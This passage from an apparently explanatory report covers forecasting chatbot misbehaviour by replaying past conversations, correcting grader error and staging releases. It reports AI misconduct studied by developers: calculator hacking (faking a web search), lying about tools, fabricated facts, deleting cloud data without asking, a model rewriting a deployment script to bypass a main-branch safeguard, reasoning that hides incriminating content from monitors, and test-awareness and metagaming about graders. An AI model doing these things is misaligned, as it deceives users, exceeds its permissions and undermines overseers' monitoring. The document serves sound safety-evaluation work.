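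The study's main preregistered hypothesis was that replay would beat the no-change forecast, scored by the probability each forecast assigned to the observed counts. The data did not support this (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about two times in three. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. Its large gain on lying about tools almost cancelled out its large loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap.

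Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better on the larger changes, which matter more. It came closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. The split also favours replay in the first group by construction, because a no-change forecast is always wrong there by a factor of at least 1.5.

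A developer can, however, see before release where the replay forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, a large difference did not indicate which of the two would be more accurate. They differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours. The replay forecast was closer to the true rate for four of these, including lying about tools and helping with violent crime, and further from it for the other four, including harassment and fabricating facts.

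Such a forecast is therefore a good reason to read the replies and check the software, but it isn't enough on its own to approve or cancel a launch. OpenAI treated its first published forecasts similarly. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls them a pilot, used mainly to look for worrying increases that would need more investigation.

Difficult prompts can also produce inaccurate forecasts because a model has learned to handle them. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent crime, which led to a forecast of 0.7 bad replies per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, close to the 12.0 forecast by replaying recorded conversations.

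### Corrections to the preregistered analysis

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replay software more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model had been public for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the forecasts based on difficult prompts, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The copying error made the no-change forecast look far too low. Both corrections improved the results of the methods that replay was compared against.

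| Version | Better than no change | p | Better than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Replay showed no significant advantage over the no-change forecast in any version. Its advantage over the difficult prompts is more plausible, but Williams and colleagues don't treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts were made before release. They did not beat the prompts significantly, though a comparison of nine behaviours could easily miss a real difference.

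The more realistic software did not improve every forecast. At release, the system card implied a rate of about 47 harassing replies per 100,000. The April forecast of 36.5 was further from the actual rate, which was 63.4.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found it when they audited a replay of that release, so OpenAI could have known about it beforehand. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new above the detection threshold of about 3 per 100,000.

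Finding a behaviour is easier than forecasting its rate. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem almost to disappear, but it became three times as common as with GPT-5.2. The error is too large to be chance, because 200,000 replayed prefixes would have produced about 70 cases at the actual rate, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

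To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations after release. The error in a forecast then splits into two factors:

forecast / actual rate = (replay on old prefixes / replay on new prefixes) × (replay on new prefixes / actual rate)

The two replays use the same model and software, so any difference between their results comes from the prefixes. The replay on new prefixes has the same mix of conversations as the live product, so any difference between those results comes from the replay software. With perfect software, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The software must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking.

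The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a fault they have since fixed. Preparing the conversations can also distort them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that removing personal details may have made the grader report fabricated facts where there were none.

The two factors can also cancel out. If the old prefixes double a rate and the software halves it, the forecast will be exactly right, and the team will trust a method that may fail badly next time.

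A developer can measure the software's error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations, where the true rate is already known. For harassment, replaying GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000, but its real rate was 56.0. The forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 therefore suggested almost no change. Multiplying the old real rate by the ratio of the two replays gives

56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4

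which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original forecast was. The same correction improves the forecast for four of the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures and worsens it for four. The median error falls from about 1.5 times to 1.25. It is worth doing, but it can't rescue a forecast if the software affects the two models differently.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this kind of comparison, reporting the difference between replays of GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and with the new GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates in the GPT-5.5 replay differed from GPT-5.5's real rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, but judged the rise too small in absolute terms to change the model's overall risk. It counted any change with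 a p-value below 0.1 as significant and did not adjust for testing many behaviours. Among 20 behaviours whose rates had not changed, that rule would flag up to two on average.

OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much since making them. A developer that expects to improve its software should keep a working copy of the version it used for each forecast.

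Rates also change while the model stays the same. For the median behaviour, the researchers found more variation between weeks within a release than between releases. The change between releases was larger only for the behaviours that varied most. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so not all of the variation came from users. Still, a forecast may be right for the second week after release and wrong for the sixth. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but now think the most recent conversations might have been better.

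### Replaying agents that use tools

Replay is harder for an agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run code or contact other services. The files and services will have changed since the original conversation, and connecting an unreleased model to live files and services would be dangerous because it could delete data or leak secrets.

Williams and colleagues had another model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, using GPT-5.5 to continue conversations that GPT-5.4 had handled. A judge model then compared the real continuation with the simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

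The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. The judge now picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original conversation is useful partly because it records failures, such as a service that was briefly down, and unexpected failures often lead models to misbehave. The conversation is less useful when the new model approaches the task differently.

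A simulation can seem realistic to a judge and still give an inaccurate forecast, since the judge may miss the small details that provoke misbehaviour. Better evidence of accuracy comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks, which gave rates of misbehaviour roughly within the margins of error of the real ones. Replays also showed more serious overreach with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used Sol.

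In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs as serious misbehaviour and 34 of Astra's, 53% fewer. In one of the flagged runs, Astra rewrote the deployment script to permit an exception to a safeguard that allowed deployments only from the main branch of the code.

Part of the fall may be because the monitor relies largely on a model's written reasoning, where Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information, according to the same card. OpenAI also included only tasks whose files it could reconstruct, all of them from its own employees. It therefore treats the result as evidence about internal use, not as a measure of safety among its customers.

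### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test results misleading if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced alignment test results, and cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. Replay should reduce the problem because the prompts come from real users.

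Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real use or a test. They also had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about graders or oversight.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
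|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

By these measures, replayed conversations are much more like real ones than traditional tests are, partly because traditional tests are easy to recognise. The classifier identified them mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

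The classifier found few signs of a test in either kind of conversation (5.4% and 5.1%), but these rates don't measure how the model behaves when it does suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise distinguishes whether a model can recognise a test when asked from how awareness of a test affects its behaviour. A model might be able to identify a test but never consider whether it is in one while working, or it might suspect one without writing this down.

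The replay produced far too few cases of calculator hacking, apparently because of the software, so behaviour can differ in a replay even when signs of awareness are rare. To find out whether a model behaves the same way in a replay, a developer has to compare its replayed and real rates of misbehaviour, as the error analysis does.

A low rate of evaluation awareness isn't guaranteed for other models or for agents. In the Codex replay, signs of it appeared in the reasoning in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, but those came from several older models, so part of the gap may come from Astra being more suspicious in general. OpenAI also found that metagaming was almost equally common in real use and in the replay. When it excluded every task on which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags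 than Sol. Suspicion stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated suspicion still could.

Some situations will look like tests no matter how realistic the software is. The AI Security Institute notes in its study that many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a model given such work has good reason to suspect a test. Replay can't solve this, because there are no recorded conversations of that kind.

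### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't read ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. That is surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were two to three years old, but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

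Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations from 2023 also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although nobody could have encountered the behaviour when those conversations were recorded. A new model can therefore produce a failure that doesn't appear in the prefix.

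Errors with WildChat were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with tools or longer tasks as for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Researchers can learn something from WildChat about whether a model swears at people, but they need other data to learn whether it lies about finishing a day's coding.

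Outsiders also lack the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders could read. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain. Their forecasts also used OpenAI's complete safety software, which an outside tester may not be able to reproduce.

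Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to identify anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked these models almost identically. This might mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour. The researchers also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. The agreement is therefore not a good reason for a developer to skip high-stakes tests.

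### Reactions, uses and abilities missing from old conversations

OpenAI's replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. A replay with a sycophancy grader would probably have detected the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, because the flattery was visible in single replies. But the replay could not have shown whether flattered users would come to depend on the model, or bring it problems they had previously taken to friends.

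A new model can also lead conversations into situations that were rare with the old one. Suppose both models encourage a user's delusion in 10% of replies once a conversation has turned delusional. With the old model, 1% of replies come from such conversations, so the replay forecasts that 0.1% of all replies will encourage a delusion. If the new model's earlier replies make people more likely to continue these conversations, and their share rises to 5%, the actual rate will be 0.5%. The replayed replies are typical of the new model, but the replay misses this increase because the old model shaped the conversations that led up to them.

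In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Errors due to prefixes were modest between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which served much the same users in much the same product. The researchers warn that the method may not work as well when a model's capabilities change suddenly. If a release adds access to email, for example, the old logs contain no requests to search an inbox and no evidence of how the model would handle a malicious message it found there.

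People also ask for different things as models become more capable. Users who know that a model loses track after an hour give it short tasks, so the logs contain short tasks. If its successor can work for a day, people will start to give it larger projects and access to more of their files, and they will supervise it less. Replaying the old short tasks would miss any misbehaviour that begins only after several hours of work.

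A limited release can supply some of the missing conversations. For its internal forecast of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took prefixes from conversations with GPT-5.5 and with an unfinished version of Sol that employees were already using. A developer can also take prefixes from a beta test of the new model, replay them with each later version, and reweight the results to match the expected users. The beta conversations include people's reactions to the new model and some of the new things people try with it, but only those the beta testers thought of.

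## Monitoring that can confirm or refute the forecast

Beta tests, reweighting and replays forecast how a model will behave at full release. Monitoring can show whether a forecast was right only if the developer decided beforehand what would count as wrong. No standard procedure exists. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US standards agency NIST. They found that validated methods, and even common terms, were at an early stage. Practitioners still disagreed about how often to monitor and how much of the checking people should do.

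### Writing down the forecast

Before widening access, the team should record each predicted rate or effect, its range, the time window and the result that would refute it. For the reweighted beta test with a forecast of 1.43%, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model endorses a user's false claim |
| Unit | Conversations |
| Users | Everyone on the free and paid consumer plans |
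| System | The released product, with all filters on |
| Forecast | 1.43%, with personal advice at 70% of use |
| Range | 0.8% to 2.2% |
| Window | Days 7 to 21 after full release |
| Refutation | A rate outside the range in 10,000 random conversations |

The range is wider than the 1.0% to 1.9% given by the beta test's sampling error alone, because the sample taken after release has its own sampling error and advice might make up between 60% and 80% of conversations. If advice makes up 80%, the forecast is 1.62% and the two samples together have a 95% margin of error of 0.55 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 2.2%. The same calculation at 60% gives the lower limit.

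The team should check that some plausible result would fall outside the range. A true rate twice the forecast would almost certainly produce one. The approval forecast is much weaker. The new version was expected to trail by 0.9 points, plus or minus 2.9, so any result from a 3.8-point loss to a 2-point gain would be consistent with the forecast. Monitoring can hardly refute such a forecast, and the team would learn more from a larger test before release.

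The entry for the system matters because filters can hide what the model does. OpenAI's forecasts in the GPT-5.4 system card left out the other safeguards, and the company expected fewer violations in the live product. Comparing such forecasts with replies that had passed through the filters would test the model and the filters together.

The window in the example is the one Williams and colleagues used for GPT-5.4. Starting after a week leaves out many people who only came to try the new model. The team should still watch for problems from the first day, but judge the forecast by the window it chose. Slow effects need a second, later window. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a 2026 workshop for 15 online platforms said a change in how a social network ranks posts can take about a month to have half its long-term effect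 on daily users.

Someone outside the team should keep a dated copy of the record and check its figures against the original data. This check would have made it easy to catch OpenAI's mistake in copying GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts. The team can still amend a forecast after release, as long as nobody has looked at the results.

### Freezing the grader and correcting its errors

The team should also keep the grader fixed, including the grading model, its instructions and the part of the conversation it reads. A different grader could produce a different rate even if the chatbot behaved the same. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and data sets change. If a team has to replace its grader, it can run the old and new graders on the same conversations and regrade the stored beta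 test with the new one.

A frozen grader still makes mistakes, and for a rare behaviour its false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose 10 in 100,000 conversations show the behaviour. If the grader flags all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the others, about 100 conversations, only about 9% of its flags are correct.

If the team knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the rate. Let θ be the true rate, s the share of real cases that the grader flags, and f the share of other conversations that it flags. The share of all conversations that it flags is then

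p = θs + (1 − θ)f

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. If the grader in the example caught only 80% of real cases, it would flag about 108 conversations in 100,000. The formula would then estimate the true rate as (0.00108 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), or about 10 per 100,000. If the true rate doubled, the flags would rise only from 108 to 116, and a team watching the raw count might not notice.

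To estimate s and f, people label some conversations that the grader has also labelled. With n graded conversations, m₁ labelled real cases and m₀ labelled others, the standard error of θ is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)

This works well for a common behaviour. Suppose the true rate is 10%, and the grader catches 90% of real cases and flags 5% of the others. With 10,000 graded conversations and labels for 200 real cases and 1,000 others, the margin of error is about 1.7 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, f, so further labels should go mainly to conversations without the behaviour. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten conversations of each kind first, then using the estimated error rates to decide how to divide the rest.

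For a rare behaviour, the correction can fail completely. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the team believes that the false-positive rate f is 0.1%. If f is really 0.09%, the formula gives a negative rate. If f is really 0.11%, it gives 22 or 23 per 100,000. The team would have to label about 380,000 conversations to estimate f to within 0.01 percentage points.

Having people check every flag takes much less work. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, they would read 108 and find about 8 real cases. Dividing by 0.8, to allow for the cases the grader missed, gives 10 per 100,000 again. With only 8 cases, the 95% interval is still wide, from about 4 to 20, but the false alarms no longer affect it.

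This method depends on knowing what the grader misses. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader for AI agents that handle transactions recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. It flagged nothing on one dataset. Without human labels, that result puts no upper limit on the true defect rate, because a grader that can't recognise a defect will flag nothing even when the defect is common.

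The same grader can also have different error rates on the old and new models. Suppose both models endorse false claims in 2% of conversations, and the grader catches 80% of these cases for each model. It wrongly flags 1% of the old model's other conversations but 2% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model writes longer replies. If the team corrects both measured rates using the grader's error rates on the old model, it will get 2% for the old model and 3.2% for the new one, and wrongly report a large increase.

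*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a problem with AI graders that marked two models' answers to exam-style questions. On biology questions, one grader's s − f was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, where zero is no better than chance. In the most serious failure, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. The team therefore needs new human labels for each model, at least until it has evidence that the grader's error rates are similar for both.

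### Random and targeted samples

To estimate a rate, the team draws a random sample in which every conversation in the window has the same chance of selection. Such a sample contains too few rare failures to find them efficiently, so the team looks for new problems in a separate, targeted sample of suspicious conversations, such as unusually long ones or those with complaints. Failures are overrepresented in the targeted sample, so using it to estimate their rate would give too high a figure.

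Suppose a random sample of 20,000 conversations contains 40 cases of a behaviour, or 0.2%. A targeted sample of 5,000 contains 250 cases, or 5%. Combining them gives 290 cases in 25,000 conversations, or 1.16%, almost six times the true rate. If the team doubles the targeted sample the next month, the combined figure will rise to 1.8% even though the model has not changed.

The team can combine the samples if it knows each conversation's chance of selection and weights the results to match. If the targeted conversations are a random sample of the most suspicious 1% of traffic, and the behaviour occurs in 5% of them and about 0.15% of the rest of traffic, the overall rate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.15%, or about 0.2% again. The team can't do this with conversations that an employee picked by instinct or that users sent in, because nobody knows their chance of selection.

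When the targeted sample turns up a new problem, the team defines it, tests a grader on that definition, and counts cases in a new random sample. The team also needs to sample the same unit that the forecast is about. A forecast about conversations needs a uniform sample of conversations, because a uniform sample of replies would include more from long conversations.

### Choosing a comparison

The random sample is enough to check a forecast of prevalence, but checking a forecast of an effect also requires a comparison with the old version. The easiest comparison is with the old model's rate before the launch, which takes almost no extra work if the logs and grader already exist. However, it can't separate the new version's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, notes that a launch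 often coincides with advertising, press coverage and seasonal changes in demand.

Randomising the order of access removes most of this confusion. For example, the developer could randomly assign a quarter of accounts to each week of a four-week rollout. Suppose the old model's rate of bad advice was 0.9% before launch. In the second week, the rate is 2.0% among people with the new model and 1.2% among those still waiting. Compared with the rate before launch, the new model appears to add 1.1 percentage points. But the old model's rate has also risen by 0.3 points, perhaps because of exams, so the new model accounts for 0.8 points.

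This design delays the launch for some users by up to three weeks, but everyone eventually gets the new version. The comparison with the old version ends when the last group gets access, so it can't measure effects that take longer to appear. People who know a better model is coming may also save their harder questions for it, which would make the waiting group less typical.

A holdback group can run for longer. It keeps randomly chosen users on the old version after everyone else has the new one, so both groups experience the same seasons and news. The group can be small. The team needs about 10,000 graded conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.43%, and a holdback of 0.5% on a service with ten million users would include 50,000 people.

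However, making the holdback group smaller doesn't proportionally reduce the cost of keeping the old model running. The developer must still reserve hardware, maintain old software and support two versions of the product. Tribbia argues that many companies, especially those that sell to businesses, are unable or unwilling to do this. People in the group also miss any improvement. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms usually reserve dedicated long-term holdbacks for their most important changes.

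For most product changes, a short test may be enough to choose the right version. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions often involve quality. When Facebook sent some users only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the service at first but more than the comparison group after a year. In another experiment, Facebook removed some of the rules that demote poor content, and activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

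Workshop participants thought published work exaggerates how often effects reverse, because reversals make better stories. But companies tend to stop obviously harmful experiments early, which leaves little evidence of how harm develops. A change that makes a chatbot more flattering is probably closer to Facebook's quality experiments than to a new button, so it is a good candidate for a holdback unless the developer is already confident that the new version is harmful.

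Developers often update a model after release. When they do, a six-month holdback measures the combined effect of every update since it began, not the effect of the version whose effect the team forecast. To test that forecast, the team can compare the groups before the first major update, or keep a third random group on the version it originally released.

Tribbia proposes a substitute for companies that have no old model running. A new version might improve programming a great deal and fiction only slightly, so programmers should respond to it more than novelists. For each user, the method calculates

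quality experienced = sum over tasks of (user's share of that task × model's score on it)

It then compares people who use the same version. It uses shares from before the release, because people may shift towards tasks the new model does well.

In simulated data on 100,000 users, the method recovered 81–88% of a known effect on how often people used the product. An analysis that ignored the difference between versions recovered 63%, and one that used people's current task shares recovered 62%. Tribbia has not tested the method on real data, where programmers' habits may change for other reasons. The method also can't detect a benefit or harm that is equal across all tasks, because it compares only users of the same version. It is therefore a poor replacement for a holdback when the team wants to know whether a release was good overall.

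### Splitting the error after launch

Suppose the team grades 10,000 random conversations in the chosen window and, after correcting for grader errors, finds a rate of 2.00%. This is inside the range of 0.8% to 2.2%, so it doesn't refute the forecast, but it is well above 1.43%.

| Stratum | Forecast share | Actual share | Forecast rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 30% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
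| Personal advice | 70% | 80% | 2% | 2.475% |

With the actual shares and the forecast rates, the overall rate would have been 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 2% = 1.62%. The change in use therefore accounts for 1.62 − 1.43 = 0.19 percentage points of the error, and the higher rate within advice accounts for the remaining 2.00 − 1.62 = 0.38 points.

The change in use means the forecast was wrong about what people would ask, even if it was right about how the model would answer. The team should update the shares and reconsider any decision that relied on them. If advice makes up 80% of use, for example, the new version would trail the old one in approval by 1.6 points instead of 0.9, which strengthens the case for using the old version for advice.

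The team needs to investigate the model, the software and the users to explain the higher rate within advice. It can replay prefixes from the new advice conversations with the exact system from the beta test. If that system does clearly better than the released one, a change in the software is probably the cause. If both do equally badly, the conversations are probably harder than those in the beta. The team can also check the former beta testers' new conversations. If their rate is still about 2% while other people's is higher, the testers were unusual.

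Before spending weeks on this, the team should calculate the uncertainty of each part. The 0.19 points have a margin of error of about 0.06, because the team knows the new shares well. The 0.38 points have a margin of about 0.56, so the rate within advice may not have risen at all. Grading more of the new conversations would barely reduce that margin, since most of the uncertainty comes from the beta test's 2,000 advice conversations. A replay avoids this problem because the team can run the old system on as many new prefixes as it needs.

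The order of the calculation also slightly affects the attribution. Changing the rates first and the shares second would attribute 0.33 points to the rates and 0.24 to the shares, so the team should choose the order in advance. This choice doesn't change how many people received bad advice, so the team should judge the harm by the full 2.00%, whatever the cause.

### Scoring the forecasts

A developer with many forecasts needs a score to compare one forecasting method with another. The multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so forecasts of half and double the true rate both score 2. A likelihood score instead measures how improbable the observed count was according to the forecast. For a rare behaviour with actual rate a and forecast b, the penalty per reply, compared with a perfect forecast, is approximately

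a × ln(a / b) − a + b

Williams and colleagues used both scores, which can give very different results. The penalties below are calculated from their published rates for GPT-5.4. All figures except the multiplicative error are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Actual | Multiplicative error | Likelihood penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 73 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 105 |
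| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a much larger factor, but the forecast for fabricated facts has the higher penalty. Fabricated facts were about nine times as common, so they provided far more evidence against their forecast. The likelihood score therefore depends mostly on common behaviours. The multiplicative error weights all behaviours equally, which gives a lot of influence to rare ones whose forecasts may come from only two or three replayed replies.

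Williams and colleagues care more about multiplicative errors, because a large one can change what the developer expects to happen. They used likelihood for their formal tests because it accounts for how the sample was drawn. Neither score works if a forecast is zero and a case then appears, so the researchers added half a case to each count. For example, no cases in 200,000 replies became a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000.

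Underestimating harm is usually worse than overestimating it, but neither score accounts for this. The likelihood score even penalises a forecast of double the actual rate more than a forecast of half the actual rate. A team should therefore choose its main score in advance and also report how many serious behaviours it underestimated.

The ranges need checking as well. If a team makes 20 independent forecasts with accurate 95% ranges, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will fall outside its range. One miss is therefore weak evidence against the method, but five would be strong evidence that the ranges are too narrow.

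### Who is missing from logs and feedback

Even a random sample covers only the conversations the developer can use. The ChatGPT study excluded some users, such as those with enterprise accounts, from both the forecast and the check, so the close agreement between the two for some behaviours is no evidence of how the model behaves with those users.

Suppose a developer finds a rate of 2% in the 80% of conversations that it can analyse. If the rate in the other 20% is twice as high, the overall rate is 2.4%. The developer could ask some business customers to run the frozen grader on their own logs and send back only the counts. It should also record how many people opt out of sharing data, because a shift in that number can change the measured rate even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

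Volunteered feedback leaves out many more people. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites research showing that thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks and short comments are sparse, noisy and mostly limited to crude approval or rejection. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), researchers labelled feedback in public chat logs by hand and found that praise was rare, while later messages often contained complaints. Complaints may therefore rise when conversations get longer, even if the quality of the replies hasn't changed.

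Complaints can also fall while a problem gets worse. Suppose people click thumbs down on 0.5% of ordinary replies but only 0.2% of flattering ones. If flattering replies rise from 2% to 4% of all replies, the share of replies with a thumbs down falls from 0.494% to 0.488%.

Feedback is much better at showing what went wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise replies from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's criticism. Including the criticism raised the share of cases in which the revision resolved the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are approximate because they come from an AI judge that agreed only weakly with human labels on the real conversations. The researchers also removed about half of the feedback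 because it seemed to reflect only one user's preferences.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the cases where only the revision that used the criticism fixed the problem. An AI judge comparing the two revisions preferred the fixed one in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. An automated grader may therefore miss faults that users have already pointed out. Complaints belong in the targeted sample, where people can read them and define new behaviours to count.

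To estimate how satisfied users are, the developer can ask a short question after a small random share of conversations. Many people will ignore it, but the developer knows whom it asked, which it wouldn't with volunteered feedback. It can therefore compare people who answered with people who didn't by topic, plan and past use, and reweight the answers if the two groups differ. Rao and colleagues list the burden on users among the unsolved problems of monitoring, and asking only a few people also limits that burden.

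## Setting the stages of release and the rules for stopping

Monitoring limits harm only if the developer acts on it while few people have the new version. The developer should therefore decide before launch how large each stage will be, how long it will last and which results will stop the release.

### How large and how long

Suppose the team wants to notice a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. One case may look like an accident, so it wants a 95% chance of seeing at least ten. A Poisson count has a 95% chance of reaching ten when its mean is 15.7, so the stage needs

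15.7 × 10,000 = 157,000 conversations

At 50,000 conversations a day, that takes a little over three days. This assumes graders check every conversation and catch every case. If they catch 80%, the stage needs about 196,000 conversations, and more if many come from the same users.

On a service with five million conversations a day, one-week stages would give these results:

| Share of users | Conversations in a week | Rate with a 95% chance of ten cases | Cases if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
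|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 350,000 | 4.5 per 100,000 | 35 |
| 10% | 3.5 million | 4.5 per million | 350 |
| 50% | 17.5 million | 0.9 per million | 1,750 |

A team that began at 50% would expose users to 1,750 cases in a week to discover a problem that 35 would have revealed.

If everyone had the new version, this service would produce 157,000 conversations in about 45 minutes. But 45 minutes on a Tuesday morning would include no weekend use, few resumed sessions and almost nobody with a week's experience of the new version. People also need time to notice and report a fault, and Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to confirm the caching bug in Claude Code. Each stage therefore needs a minimum length as well as a minimum size, and a full week is sensible. The people who got the new version at 1% should keep it as others join, so that by the end of the third week the team has some users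 with three weeks' experience.

### False alarms from repeated checks

A team that tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when the new version is no worse than the old one. Daily checks raise the chance further. For a single measure with the same amount of new data each day, it grows from 5% at the first check to about 19% after ten checks and 25% after 20. Staff who see a false alarm in most rollouts will probably start to ignore the alarms.

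A sequential test lets the team check as often as it likes while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. A one-sided version works like this:

1. Before launch, the team chooses an acceptable rate, such as 1 per 10,000, and an unacceptable one, such as 2 per 10,000. At 50,000 conversations a day, these mean an average of 5 or 10 cases a day.
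2. Each day, the team calculates how many times more probable the count so far is at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. For x cases in d days, this likelihood ratio is L = 2ˣ × e^(−5d).
3. If L reaches 20, the team stops the rollout. Otherwise, it carries on and checks again the next day.

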